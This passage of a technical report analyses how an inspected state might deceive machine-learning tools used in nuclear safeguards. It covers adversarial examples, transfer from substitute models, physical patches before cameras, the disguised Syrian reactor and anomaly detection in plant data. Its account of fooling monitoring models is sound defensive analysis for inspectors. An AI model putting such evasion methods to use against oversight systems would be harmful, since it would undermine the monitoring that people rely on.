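Several of these accounts could be partly right, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that none is widely accepted. For inspectors, the disagreement matters most in predicting transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to mislead another. If the weakness comes from patterns in the data, a state could train its own model on similar images and expect it to share weaknesses with the inspectors' model. If it comes from high dimension alone, every model would have adversarial examples, but not necessarily the same ones. Experiments with small models support the first possibility. Stevinson and colleagues found that 98% of adversarial examples transferred between models whose training data forced them to arrange concepts in nearly identical ways, compared with only 5% between models whose arrangements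 varied freely.

### The inspected state as an adversary

A threat model is a statement of what an adversary wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories (Kegelmeyer, 2023), advises spending 1% of a project's initial budget on writing one, including the adversary's costs and strategy. Most early research on evasion was unrealistic by that standard, because its adversary knew every internal parameter of the model, could run it at will and could change any pixel by any amount that a person wouldn't notice. An inspected state's position differs on each of these points and is not always worse.

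A state that has diverted material wants the model to leave just one kind of event unflagged. But it needs that error for as long as the event lasts and from every camera that covers it, whereas a laboratory attack succeeds if it changes the answer for a single picture. The state has more freedom in how it alters the scene, because its changes need not be invisible. If the model flags nothing, perhaps nobody will look at the footage, and if somebody does, the scene only has to pass for ordinary work. A state might also want the opposite error, a stream of false alarms that leads inspectors to raise the alarm threshold or stop trusting the tool.

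The state's ability to change inputs depends on the kind of input. In a plant, it decides what passes the camera, when, and in what light, and it may have years to prepare. It can't easily edit the picture afterwards, because authentication would reveal the alteration. A medical attack that Kegelmeyer gives as a realistic example depended on such editing. To insert a fake lung cancer into a patient's scan, the attackers had to know what cancers look like and plant malware in the hospital's system. A state facing authenticated cameras has to change the scene itself, so it loses the pixel-by-pixel control that made the linear example work. It has even less control over satellite images but much more over documents, because it writes them and authentication would only confirm that they are its own.

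Attacks also differ in how much the adversary knows about the model. With full knowledge, or white-box access, an adversary has the model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) divide adversaries with limited knowledge, or black-box access, into those who see the model's scores, those who see only its final answers, and those who see neither. An adversary who sees answers can repeatedly submit altered inputs and keep the changes that work. One who sees neither scores nor answers has to build a substitute model, make adversarial examples that fool it, and rely on those examples transferring to the real model.

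An inspected state normally gets neither a score nor a list of flagged events from the machine-learning tools used in safeguards, because the results go to the inspectors. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IAEA's networks for tracking spent fuel casks run on dedicated servers that receive the footage remotely. Euratom's inspectors review their footage in Luxembourg.

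### What the state can find out about the model

A state can learn a good deal about these tools from published research. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues published the general design of Euratom's tool, which puts small classifiers on top of a pretrained network. Thomas and colleagues name the type of network they use (convolutional), the objects it looks for and the program that displays its results. The amount of data such models need is also public. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* describes a detector that was trained on about 1,900 images and scored 92.9% on a standard measure of accuracy. Detectors trained on fewer images did nearly as well. An operator can photograph its own plant to get training images, so inspectors should assume that a determined state could build a plausible substitute for their model.

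If the model runs elsewhere, a state cannot learn anything about it by taking apart the camera in its facility. It could if inspectorates moved the analysis into the camera or onto a computer at the site. Arms control already faces this problem. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) notes that the country whose warheads are being checked has a strong incentive to cheat and may get access to the equipment with no inspector present, and it calls authentication an open problem in that field.

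However, the state lacks the parts of the tool that inspectors make themselves. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues explain in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* that inspectors label the images and can't outsource the work because the footage is sensitive. The Joint Research Centre describes training in a very secure environment with restrictive rules on data. The state doesn't have the finished classifier or its threshold, and it may not know which pretrained network the classifier was built on.

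A state could try to infer what the model flags from what inspectors do. If they ask about an event or arrive for a visit, that suggests something attracted their attention. But this feedback is late and ambiguous. A seal, a satellite image or a random selection may have prompted the question, and silence may mean that the model missed the event or that a reviewer saw the flag and found nothing wrong. A harmless trial will usually draw no question whether or not the model flags it, while a trial suspicious enough to draw one puts the state at risk.

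A state learns little from a single trial that draws no response from inspectors. Suppose, as an invented example, that the state thinks a trick has a 50% chance of working, and that inspectors visibly follow up one in five flagged events. After one trial without a response, the state should raise its estimate only to 56%. After ten, it could be 90% confident, but if the trick did not work, there was an 89% chance that inspectors would visibly follow up at least one of those trials. An adversary who can query a model online may make thousands of attempts without this risk.

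The protection is weaker for newer tools that let a reviewer search footage by typing a description, like the one Puyleart and colleagues tried. These tools need no private training, so if the underlying network is public, a state can download it and know everything about the tool except the reviewer's wording and the threshold. Inspectorates save labelling time but lose most of the secrecy that labelling gave them.

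### How often attacks transfer

Since the state has to work from a substitute model, its chances depend on whether its adversarial examples transfer to the real one. Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred attack methods on the same 1,000 images, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness steps. They made most of the adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which analyses a picture by combining small neighbouring patches. They then tested the examples on other convolutional networks and on vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of the picture from the start.

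Adversarial examples made with a basic method on ResNet-50 misled that network 99.6% of the time, but they misled a standard vision transformer only 7.5% of the time. The best method in the benchmark misled that transformer 90.6% of the time without access to it. Judging the risk by the basic method would therefore have made using a different kind of network look like good protection.

The table sets these figures beside two other studies. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured the transfer of attacks between models for medical images. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked detectors of AI-generated pictures. Each detector combined a public pretrained network (the backbone) with a small private classifier.

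| Study | Adversary's substitute | Model under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, basic method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16, also convolutional | 36.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, basic method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, best method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | 90.6% |
| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | Convolutional network | Other convolutional networks | 72–82% |
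| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | Vision transformer | Other vision transformers | 91–93% |
| Musso and colleagues | Same backbone | Detector built on CLIP | 100% |
| Musso and colleagues | Same backbone | Detector built on DINOv2 | 56% |
| Musso and colleagues | Different backbone | Detector built on DINOv2 | 8–10% |

The results of Musso and colleagues are the most relevant to safeguards, because Euratom's tool has the same two-part design. An adversary that didn't know the private classifier did almost as well as one that knew everything, which succeeded 100% of the time against CLIP and 62% of the time against DINOv2. In the main test the adversary had trained on the same data as the detector, but success rates were also high when the data differed. If a state knows the backbone, a private classifier for each camera may therefore protect a tool much less than its designers hope. *Zero-Sacrifice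 Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) already assumes that attackers have the public network and lack only the model built on it.

A state that doesn't know the backbone can guess, since only a limited number are popular. It can also attack several substitutes at once. In the benchmark, using four convolutional networks instead of one raised the success rate of a simple method against the vision transformer from 14.5% to 32.2%. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that attacks transferred much less often from a convolutional network to a vision transformer than in the other direction, so a state's choice of substitute could greatly affect its chance of success.

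These rates probably overstate what a state could achieve against surveillance. In nearly all of these tests, the researchers edited image files directly, which authentication is meant to prevent. The benchmark also counts any wrong answer among 1,000 categories as a success, even mistaking one breed of dog for another. Success rates fell sharply when the adversary had to produce one particular wrong answer. The method that had reached 90.6% on the vision transformer fell to 13%, and the best comparable method reached 41.5%. The difficulty of deceiving a model with only two categories lies somewhere between these cases, because the adversary needs one particular wrong answer but the model has no other wrong answers to give.

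Patches come closer to what a state could do, because they change only one part of the picture. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches designed for convolutional networks on several vision transformers. Success rates ranged from 40% to more than 99%, depending on how each transformer had been pretrained. An inspectorate that chose its network for accuracy alone could unknowingly choose one at either end of that range.

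The length of an event also matters. Suppose it appears in 20 images and the state has a 90% chance of misleading the model on each. If the errors were independent, the model would miss all 20 only 12% of the time. But successive images from a fixed camera are very similar, so a change that works on one is likely to work on the next, and the real chance is between 12% and 90%. No inspectorate has published a measurement that would narrow this range.

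In a 2022 Sandia position paper, *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, Wendt found little evidence that anyone was using most of these attacks in the open, though he expected them to become common soon. A state that deceived an inspectorate this way would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Keeping details of a model secret can make it harder to deceive. Kegelmeyer recommends that anyone who runs a model should "expose no more model information than necessary", and Eugenio (2024) repeats the advice in a later Sandia talk, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. For DINOv2, an adversary that knew the backbone succeeded 56% of the time, and one that worked from a different backbone succeeded at most 10%.

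Secrecy can also make it harder for inspectors to judge a model's output. Kegelmeyer warns that tools for explaining a model's decisions reveal information that an adversary can use. A model that identifies vehicles might report only "enemy tank", which reveals little, but its user then can't tell whether it was 70% sure or whether it gave a 20% chance to a school bus. Safeguards inspectors can mostly avoid this choice because the inspected state doesn't use the model, so an inspectorate can show its own reviewers every score without sharing any with the state.

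The difficulty is that member states accepted material accounting partly because they could see how it worked, and they can't see how learned models work. *Applied machine learning for next generation nuclear safeguards*, Sandia National Laboratories' summary of research by three American laboratories, describes traditional safeguards as "interpretable and proven" and the newer methods as difficult for operators to interpret. Experts convened by the IAEA in January 2025 advised it to maintain trust through transparency and accountability. They also listed information security among the special requirements of safeguards, but their summary doesn't explain how to reconcile it with transparency.

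However, states want different things from disclosure. An inspected state wants to know how inspectors will judge it. As long as people draw the conclusions, inspectors can show the state the footage, and it can dispute what the footage shows without learning the model's score. This is less satisfying if inspectors use the model to decide where to go and visit one country's plants more often than another's, because choosing what to examine is also a kind of judgement. The other member states want to know that nobody is misleading the tool, so they need its miss rates and the results of attempts to attack it. An inspectorate could publish these, at least in summary, without releasing the model.

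Cryptographers usually assume that the enemy knows the whole system except for a key, which they can replace if it leaks. Random sampling fits this assumption well, with the secret draw for each inspection as the key. A trained model makes a poor key because it stays in use for months or years, many people handle it, and member states help to develop the software around it. Inspectors may not find out that it has leaked, and if they do, they have to train a new model and repeat the long validation.

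An inspectorate could reasonably publish what its models look for, how it tests them and how often they fail, while keeping the parameters, thresholds and labelled images secret. It would still be unwise to rely on that secrecy when estimating the probability of detection. The jump from 7.5% to 90.6% in the benchmark came entirely from better attack methods, with no new information about the target, so a model that is safe today because a state knows little about it could become vulnerable without any leak. It would be safer to plan using the detection probability against a state that has the model.

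## Camera footage and satellite images

To deceive the inspectors' model, a state has to get a misleading image into the model, even if the state has its own copy. The state controls the room that a plant camera films and the ground that a satellite photographs, but not the camera or the satellite.

### From the scene to the reviewer

*Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes the IAEA's Next Generation Surveillance System. Its cameras are in storage areas, near spent fuel ponds and at every point through which nuclear material can pass. They take still pictures because these use less battery power than video and are easier to analyse. The interval between pictures ranges from one second to ten minutes or more. Inspectors choose longer intervals for stores where moving anything requires a crane, because the work takes long enough for the pictures to capture it.

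A surveillance camera's optical sensor, electronics and secret cryptographic keys sit together in a protected unit, inside a housing that shows signs of tampering if anyone opens it. Within that unit, the camera signs each picture by computing a code from the picture and a secret key. If anyone later changes a single pixel, the code no longer matches. The pictures travel to the inspectorate over an encrypted link, or inspectors collect them at the plant. Motion-detection software and machine-learning models, such as the Joint Research Centre's tool, then pick out pictures for inspectors to review.

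| Stage | Who controls it | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and lighting | Operator | Declarations, radiation readings and visits to compare with the pictures |
| Space in front of the lens | Operator | Other cameras that have this one in view |
| Sensor and signing | Inspectorate, with equipment that stands in the operator's building | Tamper-indicating housing |
| Transmission | Partly outside the inspectorate's control | Signature and encryption |
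| Model | Inspectorate | Restricted access |
| Final review | Inspectorate | Training and a second reviewer |

Someone who controls only the network can delay or block pictures but can't alter them without invalidating the signature. A blocked picture leaves a gap, which inspectors can ask about. The state has the most influence before the camera creates a file to protect.

### Altering the file and altering the scene

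A state that wants to mislead inspectors with a picture can alter the file or the scene. Authentication is meant to expose changes to the file, but a picture of a misleading scene will still carry a valid camera signature because the file has not been changed.

Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues explain in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that signing begins at the camera, so it can't reveal "before the lens" tampering. If someone puts a photograph of the room in front of the lens, the camera signs a picture of the photograph. They suggest overlapping cameras, each with another camera in its field of view, as a partial remedy.

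They also tested a way for inspectors to change the scene themselves. In their mock-up, they pointed a safeguards camera at a toolbox through about two metres of mirrors and lenses, and small lamps beside the camera projected a spot of light onto the toolbox. The lamps had four wavelengths, and a blue spot was visible even in a brightly lit room. In practice the light could be much fainter, since software can find it by comparing one picture with the next. In 2014 they had not yet automated that step.

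Like random sampling of containers, the method relies on a choice the state can't predict. If the inspectorate picks one of the four lamps at random for each picture, an old recording would match ten pictures in a row only about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). A clock on the wall is little proof that the footage is current, because its owner can set it to any time.

A correct response to the light shows that the camera is filming the room live, but inspectors need other evidence that a container holds what its label says or that the work in view is what it appears to be. The IAEA often analyses pictures together with readings from radiation detectors, so that a picture can explain a change in radiation and the detectors can reveal something the picture doesn't show.

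### Sandia's attack on pictures of uranium cylinders

In the best-known demonstration on safeguards images, *Deep Deception* (2023), Farley and Katinas altered image files. They attacked a highly accurate model that recognised cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas. They changed a subset of pictures from a public collection called Limbo in ways that people could not see, and the model misclassified every altered picture. They also succeeded with pictures that contained more than one target object, and demonstrated a method of detecting such attacks.

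They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to a picture that produces a wrong answer. In its standard form, the attacker needs the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel affects the score. The attacker adjusts the picture in many small steps, recalculating the gradients after each one. Wendt notes that later researchers found ways to cause errors without gradients, so keeping the gradients secret doesn't rule out such an attack.

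The 100% success rate is not very surprising, because the basic form of the Carlini–Wagner attack does not limit how much it can change an image, and it nearly always succeeds against an undefended network. An attack with a fixed limit fails whenever the smallest effective change exceeds that limit. More importantly, the changes were too small to see, so a reviewer who checked the altered image would have noticed nothing odd.

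An earlier talk, *Deep Deception* (Farley, Gastelum and Shead, 2022), used the same attack on a picture of a cooling tower. The model stopped recognising the tower after a nearly imperceptible change to the picture, though the model itself was unchanged. The slides also list the opposite error, in which the model labels a picture "cooling tower" after having correctly rejected it.

To repeat these attacks on surveillance footage, a state would need good knowledge of the model and the ability to change any pixel in the digital picture before the model reads it. It might get some of that knowledge from a substitute model. But a sealed camera signs the picture before the state can get at it, and any later edit makes the signature invalid. The state would have to extract the camera's keys, or break into the inspectorate's computers and edit the picture after the signature had been checked. An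 intruder in those computers could probably delete the model's alerts, which would be simpler than calculating an adversarial example.

An altered picture could pass unnoticed if inspectors run the model before checking signatures, or check only the pictures that the model flags. Signatures also protect only pictures from cameras that sign their images. Photographs that a state supplies or that analysts find online lack this protection, and some may be complete forgeries.

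The two studies show that images of cylinders and cooling towers are as easy to attack as images of the animals and household objects used in most research.

### What the Limbo models learned

Researchers can rarely get real safeguards pictures because the IAEA keeps them confidential, so Sandia made Limbo, a dataset of about a million artificial ones, with the kind of software that film studios use. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall describe how they built it and what models learned from it in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*. The pictures show a 30-inch type of container, which carries uranium enriched to at most 5%, and 48-inch types, which hold natural or depleted uranium. The software varied the number and position of the containers, their paint and rust, the lighting and the camera angle. Because it placed every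 object, it could label each picture perfectly.

The collection also contains several hundred real photographs for testing. Its documentation, *Limbo Data*, lists a set of adversarial examples as well. Anyone with a free account can download the collection, which helps researchers but also lets a state practice with it.

Ten models trained on 5,000 artificial pictures of 48-inch containers did well when tested on 1,000 more, with an average precision above 87% and an average recall above 85%. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that contain the object, and recall is the share of pictures with the object that the model flags.

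The results were much worse on real photographs. Gastelum and colleagues trained some models to recognise single 30-inch containers using empty backgrounds as negative examples, and others using "distractors", which were ordinary objects such as propane tanks and beer kegs. The table gives their approximate averages as numbers of pictures, for a test in which 100 real photographs show a container.

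| Negative examples in training | Precision | Recall | Containers found | Containers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds only | 28% | 50% | 50 | 50 | about 129 |
| Distractor objects | 58% | 35% | 35 | 65 | about 25 |

Training with distractors made the models more selective, but they also missed more real containers. The number of flagged pictures fell from about 179 to 60, so someone judging the change by the reviewer's workload would have seen a large improvement.

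These were rough trials. The researchers did not tune the models for best performance, the 48-inch containers in the artificial test are easier to recognise than the 30-inch ones, and models trained to locate objects found more of the containers than these did. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how well a finished safeguards tool would work, and the kinds of mistake these models made are more informative.

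Gastelum and colleagues looked for the causes by highlighting the parts of each picture that influenced the model most. They used three highlighting methods because the methods often give different results. Models trained on single containers focused on the first one or two in a row and struggled with the rest. The models mistook many cylindrical objects for uranium containers. They also mistook people for containers dozens of times, until the team added artificial people to the training pictures. Gastelum, Shead and Marshall (2022) reported in an earlier talk, *But it Looks so Real!*, that the background of a picture had an unexpectedly large effect.

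The researchers concluded that the models were learning the wrong features. Their colleagues found many of the artificial pictures hard to tell from photographs, and easily recognised the cylinders even in those they could tell apart. The models' performance changed sharply between photographs and artificial pictures, so they must have relied on details that people ignore. The researchers acknowledge that this interpretation may be controversial, although it fits the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that models use faint but predictive patterns.

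These misses happened without an adversary, so an inspectorate that finds the model missed a container can't infer that somebody attacked it. A state may not need to calculate an adversarial example if ordinary conditions already cause misses.

Euratom's tool avoids part of the problem, because inspectors train each model on footage from the camera it will be used with. But a fixed camera makes it easier for a model to learn shortcuts. If a warning lamp is always on when a cask moves, a model might learn to recognise the lamp. It would do well in every routine test but fail when a cask moved with the lamp off. Inspectors could check for this by testing each model on pictures of casks without their usual surroundings. The experts who met at the IAEA in January 2025 advised the agency to experiment with artificial training data but to assess how well the results hold up in real conditions.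 Limbo's evidence suggests that the assessment is the more important part of that advice.

### Physical objects in front of a camera

A state that can't edit the image file could try to put the misleading pattern in the scene itself. Researchers have made printed patches and solid objects that image models misjudge in photographs. This is harder than editing a file because the camera's sensor, the lighting and the surroundings all change how the pattern appears in the image. Some researchers now test such objects in driving simulators, which apply the same changes to the pattern as to the rest of the picture.

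In the linear model with 10,000 inputs, an adversary who controlled 500 pixels had to shift each by 0.4 to turn a score of 1 (relevant) into −1 (irrelevant). A patch that does this at one position may stop working when conditions change.

| Conditions | Pixels the patch covers | Largest fall in the score | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 500 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| One and a half times as far away | 222 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
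| Twice as far away | 125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Turned 70° from the camera | 171 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 40% of the contrast | 500 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The patch works only in the first row. These results are the best case for the adversary, because they assume that each part of the pattern still falls on pixels whose weights have the right sign. If the patch moves sideways so that the signs no longer match, it acts like random noise and typically shifts the score by only 0.09.

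An attacker has more leeway with a real network. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so a patch can still work after it moves. Distance also makes both the cask and the patch look smaller, so the model's score for the cask may fall even without the patch. An attacker can design a patch that works on average across many distances, angles and lighting conditions, but it usually has to be larger or more conspicuous.

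Much of this variation disappears inside a nuclear plant. The camera never moves, the lighting is artificial, and the operator can measure the distance to anything in view. Tests on road signs, which a moving car's camera views from changing distances and in all weathers, may therefore underestimate how well an attack could work against a fixed camera. Inspectors can restore some of the variation by adding a second camera at a different angle, so that one object has to deceive the software from both views, and by controlling some of the lighting themselves, which makes conditions harder for the operator to predict.

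Using a separate model for each camera should also help, but the 2026 results of Musso and colleagues suggest that it helps less than one would expect from the number of models if they all use a pretrained network that the state knows. In the 2025 tests of patches on vision transformers, success rates varied so widely that an inspectorate can't use them to predict how often patches would fool its own tool. It would have to test the tool by putting objects in front of its own cameras.

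A reviewer who saw a strange pattern on a cask would ask questions. But when a model selects the footage for review, a patch that fools the model also keeps the reviewer from seeing the pattern. The state would again risk discovery if reviewers occasionally checked a random sample of the footage that the model did not flag.

### Satellite images

A commercial company controls the sensor that takes a satellite image and the file it produces. The inspected state controls only what is on the ground. To edit the file, it would have to break into the company's systems or the inspectorate's.

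Image resolution limits how well a pattern on the ground could deceive a machine-learning tool. The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 centimetres across. A 48-inch uranium cylinder is about four pixels wide at that resolution and a 30-inch cylinder two or three, so any fine pattern on them blends into a few average colours. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels would measure six metres on each side, and an analyst would probably notice it.

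Conditions vary more in satellite images than in indoor footage. The height of the sun, haze, snow and the tilt of the satellite all change the picture, as do differences in how each company's sensors record colour. Paint also fades, and a pattern that misleads a detector on one clear morning might fail on the next pass, while a building stays in place for years. Radar satellites add an independent check because they respond to the shape and material of a surface more than to its colour. A general point from the IAEA's 2025 workshop was that combining data from several sources can provide deeper insight.

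The harm a misled model could do depends on which images people would have looked at without it. Xinhua's reported total for 2025 works out to about eight commercial images a day for the IAEA, and analysts can at least open that many. If a model only marks places of interest in images analysts study anyway, they may still notice what it missed. The danger grows if the Agency uses models to search whole countries, because nobody could check most of the images.

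A state could also disguise the whole facility as something else, which is simpler than designing a pattern to fool a detector. This would fool people as well as software, so it isn't strictly an adversarial example. It is the only one of these methods with a well-documented nuclear case.

### The reactor at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the desert of eastern Syria, at a site the IAEA calls Dair Alzour. The following April the American government announced that the building had been a reactor capable of producing plutonium, built with North Korean help. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) described the reactor as "carefully hidden from view".

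The reactor closely resembled North Korea's at Yongbyon, which analysts knew well, but an outer structure disguised it by covering the features they would have recognised. When the bombs tore the outer structure open, satellites recorded reinforced concrete walls like those at Yongbyon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *White House statement*. Syria then put up a new building over the site.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. opens dossier on Syrian facility* reported that American intelligence agencies had watched dealings between North Korea and Syria with suspicion for nearly a decade. Their information remained inconclusive until the CIA obtained dozens of photographs from a hand-held camera. Some showed the inside of the Syrian building, where the tubes for control rods and the refuelling ports were arranged almost as they were at Yongbyon. Others showed matching roof lines and rows of windows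 from the outside. Officials said they first had information identifying the building as a reactor in the spring of 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. By then, construction was well advanced.

The IAEA took much longer. In May 2011 it assessed that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, as it recalled in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024). Stronger evidence came from samples taken at three related locations in 2024. They contained uranium from human activity, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). After the government that had built the reactor fell, Syria gave inspectors access, and they excavated the site in 2026.

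On 1 September 2026 the IAEA said it could establish that Syria's former authorities had failed to report a reactor under construction, a plant for making its fuel and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Inspectors had found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor (2026). They learned of the metal because the new government reported it in July. The IAEA's board closed the case by consensus later in September, nineteen years after the bombing (Al-Monitor, 2026).

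A classifier trained to recognise reactors probably would not have helped, because it would have had few examples of this design and the disguise hid the features that those examples had in common. Cooling towers would have been an unreliable guide, since reactors that take their water from a river may not have them.

A classifier's answer would have meant little on its own, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model searches 10,000 large buildings, one of which is a reactor, and flags 95% of recognisable reactors and 1% of ordinary buildings. It would produce about 100 false alarms, so a flagged building would have only about a 1% chance of being the reactor. The model would still be useful, because it would narrow the search to about 100 buildings that analysts could study closely.

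If the disguise makes the model classify the reactor as it would an ordinary building, the model flags it only 1% of the time, and the absence of a flag is no evidence either way. An analyst who didn't know about the disguise would rely on the model's tested performance and divide the odds that an unflagged building was a reactor by about twenty. An analyst who had correctly suspected the building would therefore become less suspicious of it.

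Software that detects change might have done better. A large building going up in the desert is hard to hide from a satellite, even if its purpose is easy to hide. An alert could have led analysts to the site earlier, while some of its structure was still exposed. But they would have received similar alerts for warehouses, factories and barracks across the country. They would still have needed a reason to connect this building with North Korea to pick it out, and photographs of the inside or samples from the ground to prove what it was.

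## Plant sensors, material flows and training data

Cameras and satellites show where things move, but inspectors need measurements to know how much nuclear material a plant holds. This is hardest at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and separate out the plutonium. Such plants usually run continuously and produce thousands of significant quantities (8 kilograms of plutonium each) a year, according to Batie (2022), in *Methods for Process Monitoring to Accurately Detect and Quantify Material Holdup*. Cipiti and Shoman, in *Use of Machine Learning with On-Line Monitoring Systems for Reprocessing*, give the example of a large plant that processes over 10,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. One significant quantity is about 1% of that plant's monthly throughput, and they estimate that inspectors need measurement errors below about 0.5% to detect a loss that small.

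Inspectors get this precision from slow, expensive laboratory analysis. The operator records flows, tank levels, temperatures, pressures and radiation all day to run the plant. If a machine-learning model could detect losses in those records, inspectors would need fewer samples. But most of the instruments belong to the operator, who could falsify the records, and a model that works on genuine records might fail on falsified ones.

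### How a model learns normal operation

Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, built a typical model of this kind at Sandia and Pacific Northwest National Laboratories. Like other anomaly detectors, it learns from normal operation alone, and it works in two stages. In the first, neural networks learn to predict what the instruments in one part of the plant should read, given what went into that part earlier. The model then compares each prediction with the actual reading:

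residual = reading − prediction

If material disappears between the input and the output, the output no longer matches the prediction and the residual grows.

A single network for the whole plant did not train well, so the researchers gave each of three areas its own. The network for the columns that purify the plutonium uses the previous 200 hours of input, because their output depends on what entered them long before. An evaporator collects solution up to a set amount and then releases a batch, so its network predicts each batch from the solution that went into it. The third network covers a mixing tank, where each new batch blends with what the last one left behind.

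Residuals are never exactly zero, so the second stage learns how they normally vary. It uses an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random values and counts the splits needed to separate each observation from the rest. An unusual observation lies far from the others, so it needs few splits. The researchers set the algorithm to label 2% of normal observations "off-normal". A single such label is therefore weak evidence of a problem, and the model raises an alarm only when many occur close together, such as 10 in the last 15 hours.

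A rule like this is inflexible, so a moderate change in how often hours are labelled off-normal can greatly change the chance of an alarm. If a loss gives each hour a 70% chance of being labelled off-normal, and the hours are independent, a given 15-hour window raises an alarm 72% of the time. If the chance per hour drops to 50%, that figure falls to 15%. Shoman and his co-authors saw this inflexibility in their own results. Several alarm rules gave the same 5% false alarm rate, but the choice among them changed the detection of the most abrupt loss by 23 percentage points.

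### What the simulations found

Real plant data are hard to get, so the researchers used a simulated plant. They generated about 100 runs with varying fuel, each lasting 6,480 hours, or roughly an operating year. Calculating full radiation spectra would have taken too much computing, so they gave the model the masses of five isotopes with measurement errors added. An actual plant could not supply anywhere near a hundred years of records, and when the researchers trained the model on less data, it became much worse at detecting the harder losses.

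An earlier version of the work, *Unattended Monitoring and Machine Learning for Safeguarding a PUREX Reprocessing Facility* (Shoman and Cipiti, 2019), gives the clearest detection figures. It compared a machine-learning model with Page's test, the standard way to look for a trend in a series of MUF values. Page's test keeps a running total of the discrepancies, subtracts a small allowance each time, and raises an alarm if the total gets too high. The simulated diverter removed one significant quantity and replaced it with an equal mass of other material.

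| Duration of the loss, in balance periods | Page's test | Learned model, sensors calibrated separately | Learned model, sensors calibrated against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 62% | 27% | 96% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 14% | 87% |
| 2 | 26% | 17% | 74% |

The learned model did better on all of the losses when the sensors were calibrated against each other, but only on the fastest loss when they were calibrated separately. The model predicts one sensor's reading from another's, so if both read 1% high, the errors cancel. If the input sensor reads 1% high and the output sensor 1% low, the output always looks 2% too small, which could hide a loss or look like one. Page's test depends on the actual number of kilograms, and the 2021 study found that calibrating the sensors against each other did little for it.

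The comparison was not quite even. The learned model covered a small area around the loss, while Page's test covered the whole balance area, but the researchers assumed larger measurement errors for the learned model. They didn't state a false alarm rate, and a detection rate is hard to judge without one. All the percentages in their full results are multiples of 1/112, so each presumably comes from 112 simulated runs. That gives a margin of error of about nine points either way for percentages near 50%. The gap between 27% and 96% is much too large to be chance.

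The 2021 study, which set the false alarm rate at 5%, found the same pattern. Machine learning did worse than ordinary accounting when it lacked the special calibration and better when it had it. The better result also assumed plenty of training data, the best alarm rule and no disturbances in the plant. The study called it unlikely that machine learning would wholly replace traditional safeguards in the near future.

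Other results from the same laboratories are mixed. Shoman and Burr (2021), in *Impact Of Safeguards Measurement Errors On Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that neural networks trained in the standard way cannot outperform established statistics on data with safeguards measurement errors. Grimes, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Assessment Of Non-destructive Assay For Material Accountancy*, trained a transformer on hundreds of simulated runs, some of which included diversions, and found that it often beat the standard trend test. The transformer used operating data and radiation measurements, while the standard test used laboratory sample results. Training on examples of diversion may explain part of the difference. Still, Cipiti and Shoman (2021), in *New Approaches Utilizing Process Monitoring Data and Machine Learning*, judged material accounting a "less promising" use of machine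 learning than images and text.

### The limit set by measurement error

A better algorithm can't remove measurement error. In *The Power of Priors*, Shoman and Honnold (2022) calculate that, for a single material balance, a loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error to be detected 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. The loss needs 1.64 standard errors to reach the alarm threshold and another 1.64 to exceed it reliably. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms, the standard error of the material unaccounted for (MUF) can be at most 2.4 kilograms.

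They then give a condition for when a model of operating data could do better than that single balance:

change in the signal / error of the signal > change in MUF / error of MUF

If a diversion moves MUF by two standard errors and a tank level by three of the level sensor's standard errors, the level is the more useful signal. Cipiti and Shoman put the error of good level measurements at about 0.1%, low enough to detect a direct removal of liquid by simple arithmetic, without a learned model. But if someone replaces the missing solution with another liquid, the level doesn't change. Only a measurement of the tank's contents, such as their radiation, can then reveal the loss, and Cipiti and Shoman intended machine learning for detecting losses of this kind.

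### Diversions the model was not trained on

Shoman and Honnold also tested how well a model detects diversions that differ from its training examples. They simulated a year of hourly readings from 144 signals in an enrichment plant, with three patterns of loss, each harder to detect than the last. They trained a classifier on one pattern and tested it on all three. Then they trained it on artificial losses that a real diverter would be unlikely to choose, such as random losses at every point in the plant at once.

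The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. F1 scores can be used to compare training methods, but they are not detection probabilities. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

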